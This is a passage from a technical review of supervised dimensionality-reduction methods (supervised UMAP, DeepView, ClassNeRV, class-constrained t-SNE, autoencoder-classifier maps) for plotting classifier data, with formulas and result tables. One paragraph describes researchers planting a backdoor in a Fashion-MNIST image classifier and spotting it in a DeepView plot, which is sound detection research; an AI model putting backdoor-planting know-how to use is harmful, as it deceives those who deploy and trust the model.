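A single weak link to its own class can be enough to move a point towards that class. Suppose a point has a link of weight 1 to another class and one of weight 0.05 to its own. At the default w, step 4 reduces the first weight to 0.0067. Dividing both weights by the larger one then gives 0.13 for the other class and 1 for its own, so the point will tend to move to its own class. At w = 0, the same calculation gives 1 for the other class and 0.61 for its own, and the point probably stays where it was.

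### Neighbours, spacing and missing labels

A larger n_neighbors makes a point more likely to have at least one link to its own class, so the labels affect more points. This may be why umap-learn's developers suggest a larger value when using labels. In their tutorial on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, the plot without labels uses n_neighbors = 5 and the plot with labels uses 15, so the difference between the plots is not due to the labels alone.

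The min_dist setting affects only the layout and does not use class labels. A small value leaves more empty space around each class. UMAP also compresses groups without labels. When Damrich and Hamprecht gave it 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, it shrank the ring's width almost to a line, and the effect was stronger in larger datasets. Classes in a supervised plot therefore look crisp partly because of UMAP itself.

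Analysts can mark a point as unlabelled by giving it the label −1. Step 4 multiplies every link of such a point by exp(−1), or about 0.37, whatever the value of w. Since all its links shrink equally, step 5 restores them. An unlabelled point between two classes therefore keeps its links to both and can connect them. In a umap-learn tutorial plot where 10,000 of the 70,000 pictures had their labels removed, the classes were more distinct than without any labels but not cleanly separated.

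The tutorial also claims that its fully labelled plot keeps the structure inside each class, such as the bands in shirts and pullovers, and the arrangement of the classes, with footwear together and trousers and bags on opposite sides. The first claim is plausible because links within a class survive. The second has weaker support because it rests on a visual comparison of two plots, and only faint links connect the classes at the default setting.

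### Clothing pictures with and without labels

Projecting held-out points shows how much of the class separation carries over to new data, which a plot of the points used to fit the projection can't show. UMAP doesn't use a new point's label to place it. It finds the point's nearest neighbours among the original training vectors and uses their positions in the plot.

uwot's *Metric Learning with UMAP*, the documentation of an implementation in the R language, contains such a test on Fashion-MNIST. Its author fitted UMAP to 60,000 pictures, added the other 10,000, and predicted the class of each new picture from its nearest neighbours in the plot. Zhang and colleagues used the same split and also scored the training pictures. The table gives accuracies in per cent (Zhang and colleagues report error rates).

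| Vectors | uwot, test, 1 neighbour | uwot, test, 15 neighbours | Zhang and colleagues, training | Zhang and colleagues, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UMAP without labels | 71 | 77 | 85.5 | 75.3 |
| UMAP with labels | 83 | 84 | 98.2 | 83.8 |
| Original 784 pixels | 85 | 84 | 92.0 | 85.4 |

On new pictures, two dimensions from UMAP trained with labels do almost as well as all 784 pixels. The labels evidently helped UMAP keep distinctions that it otherwise loses when it reduces the data to two dimensions. Linear methods did much worse. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PCA scored 48.3% on the test pictures, and sliced inverse regression (SIR), which finds the same directions as LDA when used with class labels, scored 50.2%.

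In the training column, however, the plot scores 98.2%, which is higher than the score for the original pixels. The training plot makes the ten kinds of clothing look almost perfectly distinct, although a classifier that uses every pixel still gets about one test picture in seven wrong.

A plot of held-out data can still make classes look more separate than they are. In the uwot example, the clusters remained well separated for the new pictures, but some shirts, T-shirts, coats and pullovers landed in one another's clusters. A reader can see this overlap only by looking for points of the wrong colour inside each cluster.

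It is also easy to split the training and test data incorrectly. The umap-learn tutorial ends by testing supervised UMAP on photographs of galaxies, but its code uses the same array for the training and test images, so loading the test images overwrites the training images. The code therefore fits UMAP to the test images, and the final plot appears to show that it separates new galaxies about as well as the old ones.

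Zhang and colleagues' simulations show how large the gap between training and test can be when the classes really do overlap. They generated two-class data with 500 features, only ten of which affected the class, and fitted each method to 500 points. In the hardest of three settings the error rates were as follows:

| Vectors | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 500 features | 22.3 | 45.1 |
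| UMAP without labels | 24.3 | 49.0 |
| UMAP with labels | 3.3 | 44.7 |
| SIR | 8.7 | 35.7 |

Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since even the original features do much better on the training points. Labels make the gap much wider for UMAP. A training plot with 3.3% error would show two nearly pure groups, but the same map separates new points little better than chance. SIR, a linear method, was clearly better here, presumably because the class depended on a weighted sum of the features. Supervised UMAP had the lowest error in the other two settings, but it beat SIR by only about 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points.

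Zhang and colleagues judge that supervised UMAP performs well for classification, and the Fashion-MNIST results support this. However, all of these tests used pixels or simulated features rather than a network's activations.

### Numbers instead of classes

When labels are numbers, such as prices or ratings, umap-learn builds a second neighbour graph from the labels alone and combines it with the one built from the data. The target_weight parameter controls the balance between the two. The combined graph starts from every pair linked in either graph, so numeric labels can add links, which class labels never do.

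The uwot documentation has an example of this using 53,940 diamonds, with price as the target. The plot became better organised by price, but a gap opened between the cheapest diamonds and the rest. Running the layout for longer widened the gap considerably, and there is no obvious reason for it in the range of prices.

Zhang and colleagues found that numeric targets made the plots less useful for prediction. In one of their simulations, adding the target reduced the mean squared error on the training data from 3.72 to 0.20 but raised the test error from 7.92 to 9.89, compared with 5.65 for SIR. Test error also rose in all the other simulated regression datasets they report, and when they predicted how often readers shared 39,644 news articles (from 1.07 to 1.30, with 1.00 for SIR). Cutting the response into intervals and treating these as classes reduced the overfitting but was no better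 than leaving the target out. For a numeric label, an unsupervised plot coloured by the label looks like the safer choice.

### DeepView and the network's own predictions

Supervised UMAP treats each label as certain and every pair of different classes alike. A classifier provides more detail by giving each input a probability for every class. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) uses these probabilities to change the distances before UMAP finds neighbours.

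Let f(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network predicts for x. To compare two such lists, p and q, DeepView uses the Jensen–Shannon distance:

d_JS(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), with m = (p + q)/2

KL(p‖m) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c/m_c) measures how far p is from the average m. The distance is 0 when the two predictions are identical and √(log 2) ≈ 0.83 when no class has positive probability under both.

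Comparing predictions only at the two inputs would miss whatever lies between them. Two inputs that the network confidently calls ships would be at distance 0 even if a broad region of "car" separated them. DeepView therefore goes from x to y in n equal steps along a straight line, through the points p₀ = x, p₁, …, pₙ = y, and adds up the changes:

d(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ [(1 − λ)·d_JS(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ·‖pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁‖]

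When only two classes are involved and the steps are very fine, moving from a point predicted to be "ship" with probability 1 to one predicted to be "car" with probability 1 adds π/√8, or about 1.11, to the first term. Continuing to another point predicted to be "ship" with probability 1 raises the total to about 2.22. In this term, two ships on opposite sides of the car region are therefore farther apart than a ship and a car on either side of one boundary.

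The second term is ordinary Euclidean distance, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The combined distance ignores the predictions at λ = 1 and depends only on them at λ = 0, where all inputs in a region with constant predictions would collapse to a single point. A higher λ therefore gives class information less weight, whereas a higher target_weight in UMAP gives it more. The two terms have different units, so a λ of 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of the distance is Euclidean. Unless the software rescales the terms, the same λ can have a different effect on another layer or dataset.

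For λ = 0, Schulz and colleagues connect this distance to the Fisher metric, which measures a small step δ by how much it changes the predictions:

length of δ at x = √(δᵀF(x)δ), with F(x) = Σ_c f_c(x) ∇log f_c(x) ∇log f_c(x)ᵀ

For small steps δ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of d_JS) is one eighth of δᵀF(x)δ. If the classifier is smooth, the Fisher distance over the shortest path is therefore √8 times DeepView's distance. DeepView's distance requires no gradients, only the network's outputs at points along the path.

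The straight line approximates the shortest path. If a class occupies a curved region, a line between two of its members may leave the region and come back, which makes the distance too large. A line with few steps can also skip a narrow region. Schulz and colleagues rely on earlier tests in which straight lines balanced speed and accuracy well.

DeepView changes the distances before finding neighbours, so it can make points neighbours even if they were far apart in the original space. Supervised UMAP with class labels cannot do this. DeepView also groups inputs by what the network predicts. A cat that the network classifies as a dog would tend to appear among the dogs, while supervised UMAP with human labels would pull it towards the cats.

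### What a DeepView plot shows of decision boundaries

DeepView colours the background of the plot by the class the network would predict at each position. After placing the data points with UMAP, it lays a fine grid over the plane and maps each grid position back to an artificial input. This inverse map is a weighted average of stored vectors, one for each data point, with nearby points weighted most heavily. The network then classifies the artificial inputs, and the intensity of the colour shows how certain each prediction is.

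The plot therefore shows real boundaries of the network, but only on the curved two-dimensional surface of inputs that the inverse map produces. For a small colour image, that surface lies in a 3,072-dimensional space, so two regions that don't touch in the plot may well touch elsewhere in that space.

Schulz and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 91.7% accuracy. They plotted 300 test images and set λ to 0.65, the largest value they tried between 0.2 and 0.8 that did not noticeably reduce the agreement between neighbours in the plot. They measured agreement by predicting the network's output for each image from its five nearest neighbours. These predictions were correct for 96.3% of images, compared with 18.3% when UMAP used Euclidean distance between pixels. Pixel distance therefore matches the network's classes poorly. The 96.3% mainly confirms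 that the method works as intended, because it positioned the points using the same network predictions that were used for scoring.

Their check of the background is more informative. At data points used to fit the inverse map, the background colour agreed with the network's prediction 99.5% of the time. At other data points it agreed 83.3% of the time, so about one in six had the wrong colour. For Fashion-MNIST the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%.

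The researchers also added an adversarial example, an image of a ship altered slightly so that the network classified it as a car. In the plot, it lay in a small island of "car" predictions surrounded by "ship" predictions. They generated images from positions across the island, and the prediction switched from ship to car and back although the images looked much alike. This result is better evidence than the island's shape because the researchers could inspect the generated images and run the network on them.

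In another test, the researchers planted a backdoor by adding a small pattern to some Fashion-MNIST training images and changing their labels, so that the network learned to classify bags with the pattern as trousers. The network still classified 90% of clean test images correctly, so its accuracy gave little hint of the backdoor. In a plot of 600 test images, 20 of them with the pattern, some points classified as trousers lay oddly close to the bags. Images generated from that area showed bags with a mark in the top right corner. The test shows that a plot can expose a backdoor, but because the researchers knew what they had planted, it doesn't show how often an unsuspecting analyst would notice one.

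*Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) extends DeepView to language models that encode a text as vectors. DeepView's main practical limit is the number of points, because it has to run the network at several positions between every pair. The backdoor plot's 600 images make 179,700 pairs, and computing the distances took about 90 seconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. The time grows with the square of the number of points, so 60,000 images would take 10,000 times as long, or about ten days, unless the analyst computes only some of the distances.

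## Using labels to decide which errors cost most

Supervised UMAP and DeepView change the links or distances between points before laying them out. *Steering Distortions to Preserve Classes and Neighbors in Supervised Dimensionality Reduction* (Colange, Peltonen and colleagues, 2020) presents ClassNeRV, which keeps the original distances and uses the labels only to decide how heavily to penalize each error in the plot.

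A two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional data nearly always contains false and missed neighbours, but some of these errors distort the class structure more than others. A false neighbour from another class makes two classes look mixed, and a missed neighbour from the same class makes one class look split. ClassNeRV penalises these two errors more heavily, so the errors it can't avoid tend to be false neighbours from the same class or missed neighbours from different classes.

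### The two costs in NeRV

ClassNeRV extends NeRV (neighbor retrieval visualizer), which ignores labels. Venna and Kaski (2007) introduced the idea behind NeRV in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction as Information Retrieval*, and Venna, Peltonen and colleagues (2010) developed it in *Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*. They treat reading a plot as a search, in which a viewer picks a point and looks nearby for similar ones. The search can return false neighbours and miss real ones.

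NeRV turns the distances dᵢⱼ in the original space into neighbour probabilities:

pᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²), where k runs over all points except i

The width σᵢ is whatever value gives point i a chosen effective number of neighbours. The same formula with distances in the plot gives qᵢⱼ, and ClassNeRV uses the same σᵢ in both. To compare the two lists of probabilities, define

D(p, q) = Σⱼ [pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) + qⱼ − pⱼ]

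Swapping p and q changes the result, and NeRV makes use of this. The table gives the contribution of a single neighbour to each version:

| Error | p (data) | q (plot) | Term in D(p, q) | Term in D(q, p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed neighbour | 0.4 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.39 |
| False neighbour | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 2.00 |

D(p, q) mainly penalises missed neighbours and D(q, p) mainly false ones, though neither ignores the other error completely. NeRV minimises a weighted sum of the two over all points:

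Σᵢ [t·D(pᵢ, qᵢ) + (1 − t)·D(qᵢ, pᵢ)]

At t = 0.1, false neighbours count nine times as much as missed ones. At t = 1, only D(p, q) remains, which gives stochastic neighbor embedding (SNE), the predecessor of t-SNE. Venna and colleagues show that t-SNE minimises a similar divergence, so it also mainly penalises missed neighbours.

They also made a supervised version of NeRV, but like DeepView it changes the distances before the layout.

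### Separate weights within and between classes

ClassNeRV splits each divergence into one sum over neighbours of the point's own class and another over neighbours from other classes. This gives four terms, with weights that depend on the average balance t and the supervision level e:

| Error that the term mainly penalises | Weight | t = 0.5, e = 0 | t = 0.5, e = 0.25 | t = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
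| Missed neighbour, same class | t + e | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| False neighbour, same class | 1 − t − e | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Missed neighbour, other class | t − e | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| False neighbour, other class | 1 − t + e | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

When e = 0, the labels have no effect and the method is plain NeRV. Every weight has to lie between 0 and 1, so full supervision (e = 0.5, the maximum) is possible only when t = 0.5. Raising e therefore narrows the range of t an analyst can choose.

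The qⱼ − pⱼ term in D matters only because the neighbours are split by class. The term sums to zero over all neighbours of a point because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so D is then the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two sums can differ over the neighbours from one class, and without this term the cost function could become negative.

A plot that reproduces every distance has p = q everywhere, so its penalty is zero whatever the values of t and e. Labels therefore affect the result only when every possible plot contains errors. The table of eight photographs has only two units, so an error-free plot exists, and ClassNeRV would leave the dogs and foxes mixed even at full supervision.

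Separating overlapping classes is expensive. Let r be the share of a point's neighbour probability that belongs to other classes in the original space. If the plot pulls the classes completely apart at e = 0.5, the cost for that point is at least

2r + (1 − r)·log(1 − r)

This is about 0.01 when r is 1%, 0.11 when r is 10%, and 1.57 when r is 90%. The penalty in ClassNeRV for putting a gap between two classes is therefore very small if they are already distinct, but large if they overlap. With σ = 1, and ignoring the distant cats, completely separating the dogs and foxes would add a penalty of about 1.2 per animal, compared with 0 for the exact plot.

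Colange and colleagues compared ClassNeRV with other methods on three clusters of points in three dimensions. One cluster contains only blue points, a plane divides the second into a blue half and an orange half, and the third is a random mixture of green and pink. t-SNE kept the three clusters but overlapped the blue and orange halves. Supervised UMAP split both two-colour clusters, including the randomly mixed one. ClassNeRV kept the three clusters, with orange next to blue and green still mixed with pink.

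### Flattening a globe

The next test, Globe, has 512 points spread at random over a sphere, with one class in each hemisphere. No flat map of a sphere can keep all neighbouring points together, so the parameters determine where the errors occur.

| t | e | Missed, same class: weight | False, other class: weight | Resulting map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Sphere torn along a meridian and unfolded |
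| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A mixture of missed and false neighbours |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Sphere squashed flat, with the classes on top of each other |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Classes less torn than in the first map |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | Classes more separate than in the squashed map |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Least overlap between classes and least tearing within them |

The first and third maps show the choice between tearing the sphere and squashing it when no labels are used. Tearing separates neighbouring points on either side of the tear, while squashing puts points from opposite sides of the sphere next to each other. With labels, ClassNeRV can allow false neighbours within a hemisphere and still avoid them between hemispheres. The map at e = 0.5 has the clearest classes, but nearby points of the same colour on it may not be close on the sphere.

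Colange and colleagues also removed the four terms one at a time, weighting the other three equally. One hemisphere tore without the penalty for missed same-class neighbours. Both hemispheres collapsed without the penalty for false same-class neighbours, and they ended up on top of each other without the penalty for false neighbours from other classes.

Removing the penalty for missed neighbours from other classes separated the hemispheres along the equator. Full supervision also removes this penalty, but it drops the penalty for false neighbours of the same class too, and in that case the hemispheres stayed adjacent. The remaining terms still penalise a gap a little, as the 0.39 in the first table shows, so ClassNeRV discourages false gaps but doesn't rule them out.

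### Overlapping letters in Isolet

Isolet is a more realistic test, with 1,559 recordings of people saying the 26 letters of the English alphabet, each represented by a vector of 617 features. To see which letters overlap, Colange and colleagues classified each recording by a majority vote of the ten other recordings nearest to it. In the original space, this gave the right letter for 83.3% of recordings.

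Most errors were between letters that sound alike. Only 45% of the V recordings were classified as V, while 22% were classified as B and 20% as D. T was correct 53% of the time, and 27% of its recordings were classified as G. M and N were also easy to confuse, but Y was never confused with another letter. A faithful plot should therefore put B, D, E, G, P, T and V close together and Y on its own.

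The researchers then repeated the vote with distances in each plot. NCA (neighbourhood components analysis) learns a linear projection that suits nearest-neighbour classification. Like ClassNeRV, the older method ClassiMap penalises errors differently depending on the labels, but it compares distances instead of probabilities.

| Space in which the neighbours vote | Accuracy (%) | Treatment of similar letters |
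| --- | --- | --- |
| Original 617 features | 83.3 | – |
| NeRV | 71.0 | Keeps the groups, but may exaggerate the overlap |
| NCA | 83.3 | Overlaps letters that are distinct in the data |
| ClassNeRV, e = 0.5 | 91.9 | Puts similar letters next to each other |
| ClassiMap | 96.8 | Keeps the group around B, but not M with N or C with Z |
| Supervised UMAP | 99.4 | Separates nearly all letters |
| Supervised Isomap | 100 | Separates all letters |

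Supervised Isomap has the highest accuracy of these methods, but accuracy doesn't measure the quality of a plot. The vote gets about 260 recordings wrong in the original space and none wrong in the supervised Isomap plot, which is only possible if the neighbours have changed. Many recordings must have lost neighbours from other letters or gained false ones from their own, so the plot hides overlap that it should show.

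Although the vote leaves out the label of the recording it is classifying, the projection has already used that label to place the point.

When a projection scores higher than the original space, its classes look purer than they are. ClassNeRV reduces the errors from about 260 to about 126, so its plot understates how much the letters overlap, leaving out roughly half of the confusion in the original space. Supervised UMAP exaggerates the separation more, leaving only about nine errors.

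A plot can also be unfaithful when its score matches the original. The NCA plot scores exactly 83.3%, as the original space does, but it makes Q overlap with V and J with P. In the original space, classifying by neighbours identified every Q correctly and never labelled a J as a P. The average score is unchanged because the plot also loses some real confusions, which offsets the false ones it adds.

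Accuracy also doesn't measure how wide a gap is. On Globe, it was 99% for the original points, 99.8% for ClassiMap and 100% for supervised UMAP, yet supervised UMAP tore the hemispheres apart while ClassiMap kept them adjacent. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published ClassNeRV, suggested distinguishing between separating classes and segmenting them. Segmentation, the aim of ClassNeRV, gives each class its own region but lets the regions touch.

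Venna and colleagues raised the same doubt ten years earlier. They wrote that it isn't obvious how a plot's accuracy relates to its quality unless the plot is meant to help with classification. They also cited a survey of 69 papers on dimensionality reduction, 28 of which used only example plots as evidence of quality.

One alternative is to use the labels before making the plot. t-SNE and UMAP build weighted links between points in the original space, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* measures how much of each point's link weight goes to its own class. If much of it goes to other classes, a plot that cleanly separates the classes would be misleading.

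The plots rank differently when judged by how well they keep neighbours. Colange and colleagues measured this with trustworthiness and continuity, which fall as false and missed neighbours increase, respectively. On Isolet, ClassNeRV did about as well as NeRV and unsupervised UMAP, slightly worse than t-SNE, and far better than the other supervised methods. Supervised UMAP and Isomap mostly lost real neighbours, while NCA mostly added false ones.

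### Digits with random labels

Another way to test for over-separation is to give a method labels that have nothing to do with the data. Colange and colleagues did this with 8 × 8 pixel images of handwritten digits, using a random 500 of the full set's 3,823 images to keep the maps readable. They ran each method once with the true digits as labels and once with random labels.

ClassNeRV kept the digits together better than NeRV did when given the true labels, and it produced no obvious separation when given the random ones. The researchers also compared the share of same-class neighbours each point had in the plot with its share in the original space. With random labels, the average difference was close to 0 for ClassNeRV but not for the other supervised methods, which separated the meaningless classes.

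The cost formula helps explain this. With ten equally common random labels, about nine tenths of a point's neighbour probability belongs to other classes, so separating the classes completely would incur a cost of about 1.57 per point. The random-label result is stronger evidence for ClassNeRV than the Isolet score, because any separation of random labels is false. It doesn't show how the method behaves when labels are partly right, as with classes that overlap only at their edges. In that case, the Isolet plot suggests that ClassNeRV removes some of the overlap.

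Globe is artificial, and the other two datasets consist of sound features and pixels, so none of them contains network activations. Some of the NeurIPS reviewers also wanted more or harder datasets. The results are a good reason to try ClassNeRV on a hidden layer, but they don't show how well it would work there.

The method's use is also limited by its speed, because the published version compares all pairs of points and the work grows with the square of their number. Evaluating the objective function once on 60,000 activation vectors would take about 1,500 times as long as on Isolet. Colange and colleagues expect that faster approximations, like those for t-SNE, could reduce the work to roughly N log N for N points.

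### From labels to probabilities

Like supervised UMAP, ClassNeRV only checks whether two class labels match. Mustatea, Aupetit and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised dimensionality reduction technique accounting for soft classes*, replace the yes-or-no comparison with a similarity between class probabilities. For points i and j with probabilities wᵢ and wⱼ, it is

sᵢⱼ = 1 − ½ Σ_c |wᵢ_c − wⱼ_c|

If a network gives one image a 60% chance of being a cat and 40% of being a dog, and gives another image 40% and 60%, their similarity sᵢⱼ is 0.8. It would be 0 if each image were labelled only with its most likely class. The weight on a missed neighbour rises with sᵢⱼ and the weight on a false neighbour falls, so two uncertain images on either side of a decision boundary are no longer weighted as if their similarity were 0.

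Mustatea and colleagues have so far tested this version, SoftClassNeRV, on only two synthetic datasets. In one, 500 points lay on a sphere where two classes met sharply on one side and blended gradually on the other. ClassNeRV tore the sphere through the gradual part, while SoftClassNeRV tore it only along the sharp boundary. They compared the maps by eye and left numerical tests on real data for later.

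### Class-constrained t-SNE

Class-constrained t-SNE, by Meng, van den Elzen and colleagues (2024), also uses class probabilities, but in a second objective rather than as weights on errors. The plot has a landmark for each class, and a point should be near a landmark if the classifier gives it a high probability of belonging to that class. The program moves the landmarks and points at the same time.

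Let yᵢ be the position of point i and vᵤ the landmark of class u. The plot implies its own class probabilities for the point:

rᵢᵤ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − vᵤ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₛ (1 + ‖yᵢ − vₛ‖²)⁻¹

With cᵢᵤ for the classifier's probabilities, n points and m classes, the class cost is

F_class = (1/n) Σᵢ [KL(cᵢ‖rᵢ) + (λ/m) Σᵤ cᵢᵤ‖yᵢ − vᵤ‖²]

The first part makes the plot's probabilities match the classifier's. The second part, weighted by λ, pulls each point towards its likely landmarks. Without it, a point with equal probabilities for two classes could lie anywhere on the line midway between their landmarks, even far outside the plot. In a synthetic test, some points landed far away when λ was below 0.1, and all points collapsed towards a line when it was above 8. Meng and colleagues recommend values from 0.1 to 0.5.

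The points minimise

(1 − α)·F_data + α·F_class

where F_data is the ordinary t-SNE cost. The landmarks minimise F_class alone. At α = 0 the points form an ordinary t-SNE plot and the landmarks settle among them. At α = 1 the original features no longer matter, and the plot shows only what the classifier predicts. Landmarks of classes that the classifier often confuses tend to be close together.

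Unlike ClassNeRV, this method can separate classes even when the data fit perfectly into the plane. If a classifier is confident about the dogs and foxes in the photographs, the plot that fits the data exactly no longer minimizes the objective function once α is high enough.

The gaps also depend on the classifier's confidence. Suppose there are two classes, λ has no effect, and a point lies on its own landmark. The other landmark has to be 2.8 units away for the plot to show a probability of 0.9, because 1 + 2.8² is about 9, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. A probability of 0.99 requires 9.9 units. An overconfident network can therefore produce a wider gap than a well-calibrated one, even if both choose the same class for every input. Meng and colleagues note that a network's softmax class probabilities tend to overstate certainty, and they recommend calibration when the analyst needs reliable estimates.

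They tried the method on 4,000 Fashion-MNIST images with a convolutional network that classified 85% of the test images correctly. To get more realistic probabilities, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction with different units switched off at random. The t-SNE part used raw pixels as features, so the plot compares the network's output with its input and doesn't show a hidden layer.

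At α = 0.5, shirts, coats, T-shirts, dresses and pullovers were easier to tell apart than at α = 0. More usefully, pictures whose pixels didn't match their predicted class moved out of the main clusters. One group contained unusual trousers that the network had classified correctly. At α = 0 these were scattered across the plot, and at α = 1 they were mixed in with the other confident predictions. Another point was a pair of trousers that the network had classified as a dress. The researchers checked the original pictures, so these findings are stronger than if they had relied on the plot alone.

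A high α can also hide structure within a class. In plots of 3,430 visualisation papers, with eight topics as the classes, the topic "graph" formed two clusters at α = 0.5, one about graphs and trees and the other about multivariate data. At α = 0.75 the two merged. An analyst who saw only the second plot would have missed a sensible way to split the topic.

Meng and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that adds a second t-SNE loss for the similarity between class probabilities. In the mixed plots, their method generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity. The simpler method also has no landmarks, so it can't show which class an isolated point is close to.

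The paper's last example uses the plot to choose which MNIST digits a person should label next. After each round, a small network trains on the new labels, and the program sets α to the square of the network's test accuracy. Accuracy rose from 74% to 87%, and the digit clusters became steadily clearer. But α rose too, from about 0.55 to 0.76, so the plots would probably have looked cleaner even if the network had stayed the same. To see how the network itself changed, an analyst would need to compare plots with a fixed α.

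## Learned maps that mix reconstruction with classification

ClassNeRV and class-constrained t-SNE optimize each point's position in the plane directly. Another approach is to train a small neural network to compute the positions. It takes an activation vector as input and uses the outputs of a two-unit layer as coordinates. Below, "the map" means this small network, and "the studied network" means the one that produced the activations.

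### The mixed loss

The simplest map is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into two numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into a vector x̂ that should be as close to x as possible. To bring in labels, the analyst adds a classifier that predicts the class from the same two numbers, and trains all three parts together to minimise

(1 − m)·‖x − x̂‖² + m·(classification error)

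averaged over the points, with m between 0 and 1.

At m = 0, the labels have no effect, and the plot shows the two coordinates from which the decoder can best reconstruct the activations. If every layer is linear, these coordinates span the same plane as the first two principal components. For m between 0 and 1, the coordinates must support both reconstruction and classification, so the map keeps variation within a class only where it helps reconstruction more than it harms classification. At m = 1, the decoder has no influence, so nothing keeps points of the same class apart, and a class can shrink to a single point.

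The width of the gaps at m = 1 also depends on how long training lasts. With two classes and the usual classification error, a point that scores s higher for the right class than for the wrong one has an error of log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.31 at s = 1, 0.049 at s = 3 and 0.0025 at s = 6. Moving the classes apart raises s, so training can keep widening a gap after every point is already on the correct side.

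The same m can balance reconstruction and classification differently in different layers, because the reconstruction error is usually a sum over all units. If a layer has 1,000 units, there are ten class outputs, and every reconstructed unit and class output has the same squared error, then the reconstruction term is 100 times as large as the classification term at m = 0.5. The two terms are equal only at m ≈ 0.99.

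Reconstruction also constrains the map less than it seems to, because it penalises lost information but not moved points. In the dog and fox example, a flexible encoder could put the two dogs on the left and the two foxes on the right, and a flexible decoder could still recover each animal's original vector. Both errors would be close to zero for any m, even though the plot would show the wrong neighbours. ClassNeRV would leave these four points mixed.

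Becker, Lippel and colleagues (2020), in *Robust dimensionality reduction for data visualization with deep neural networks*, limit this freedom by making the decoder reuse the encoder's weights, because a decoder with its own weights could compensate for a poor encoder. Their map, ReNDA, replaces the classifier with a nonlinear version of LDA. It combines the two criteria as (1 − λ)·discriminant + λ·reconstruction, so a larger λ means less supervision, the opposite of m, and λ = 0 gives the most supervised map. They normalise the two criteria because their sizes can differ greatly.

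### From autoencoder to classifier with one coefficient

Hartono (2019), in *Mixing autoencoder with classifier*, built a map that changes from one to the other through a single coefficient, κ, which plays the role of m. Its two-dimensional layer is a flat grid of units instead of a pair of coordinates, as in Kohonen's self-organising map, an older method that ignores labels. Each grid unit j has a reference vector Wⱼ of the same length as the input. For an input x, the network works in three steps:

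1. Find the winning unit, whose reference vector is closest to x. This is the input's position on the grid.
2. Give each unit the activity Hⱼ = exp(−dist(j, winner)/S)·exp(−‖x − Wⱼ‖²/σ²), where dist is the distance on the grid. S shrinks during training, so the winner affects a smaller and smaller area around it.
3. Compute a reconstruction and a set of class outputs from these activities.

With O for the outputs and T for the target class values, the loss is

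L = ((1 − κ)/2)·Σₖ (Oₖ − xₖ)² + (κ/2)·Σₗ (Oₗ − Tₗ)²

where k runs over the reconstructed inputs and l over the classes. In an ordinary self-organising map, training always moves a reference vector towards the input. In Hartono's network, the errors from the output layer can also push it away, and κ determines how much of that signal comes from the labels.

On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, one species is easy to separate from the other two. Hartono's maps changed as follows:

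| κ | Arrangement of the three species |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | One species apart, the other two partly overlapping |
| 0.1 | The two overlapping species begin to separate |
| 0.8 | The separation is more obvious |
| 1 | All three apart, except for a few points |

There is no Iris map between 0.1 and 0.8, so it is unclear whether the change is gradual or abrupt. Mixing scatter matrices can produce an abrupt change.

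An artificial dataset of four clusters in three dimensions shows the effect of the labels more directly. Two of the clusters overlap but have different labels, and the other two share a label. At κ = 0, clusters that were close in the data stayed close on the map. At κ = 1, the overlapping clusters separated except for a few points, and the two with a shared label formed one large group. Hartono then gave those two clusters different labels without moving any points. The map at κ = 0 stayed the same, but at κ = 1 the two clusters formed two adjacent groups instead of one. Changing only the labels can therefore change the number of groups in a classifier map.

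On MNIST, the autoencoder map mixed digits that people write similarly, such as 2s with 7s, and 4s with 7s and 9s. The classifier map separated the digits into more distinct groups, but some groups still mixed 4s with 9s or 7s with 9s. Hartono suggests that these areas show where the classifier is likely to make errors. This is reasonable for the map's own classifier, but a network studied using the map might misclassify different inputs.

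Hartono judged all these maps by eye and calls the experiments preliminary. The maps clearly change with κ, but the experiments don't measure how many false or missed neighbours each setting produces. Distances on the grid are also hard to interpret, because the reference vectors of adjacent units can be close together or far apart.

### Reconstructing the class mean

The centroid-encoder uses labels without a separate classifier or a trade-off parameter. Ghosh and Kirby (2022), in *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction and Visualization using Centroid-Encoder*, keep the shape of an autoencoder but change its target from the point itself to the mean of the point's class. With f for the whole network and μⱼ for the mean of class j, they minimise

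(1/2n) Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖μⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖², where i runs over the points of class j

The map no longer has to preserve differences within a class. With two classes and only linear layers, it learns the LDA axis, just as a linear autoencoder learns the PCA plane.

In the table of eight photographs, all four cats have the target (5.5, 0.5), so a centroid-encoder would tend to merge the day and night cats. The dogs and foxes share the target (5.5, 9.5), so the loss does not reward separating them. *Feature Selection using Sparse Adaptive Bottleneck Centroid-Encoder* (2023) treats this as a weakness, because classes with close means land close together and raise the error rate. To address it, the paper adds two terms at the narrow layer, one of which pulls each point towards the position of its class mean. But an analyst who wants to see the geometry may be better off leaving such classes close together.

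Ghosh and Kirby tested the plots on held-out data by predicting each new point's class from its five nearest neighbours in two dimensions. The error rates in per cent were as follows (a dash means they give no result):

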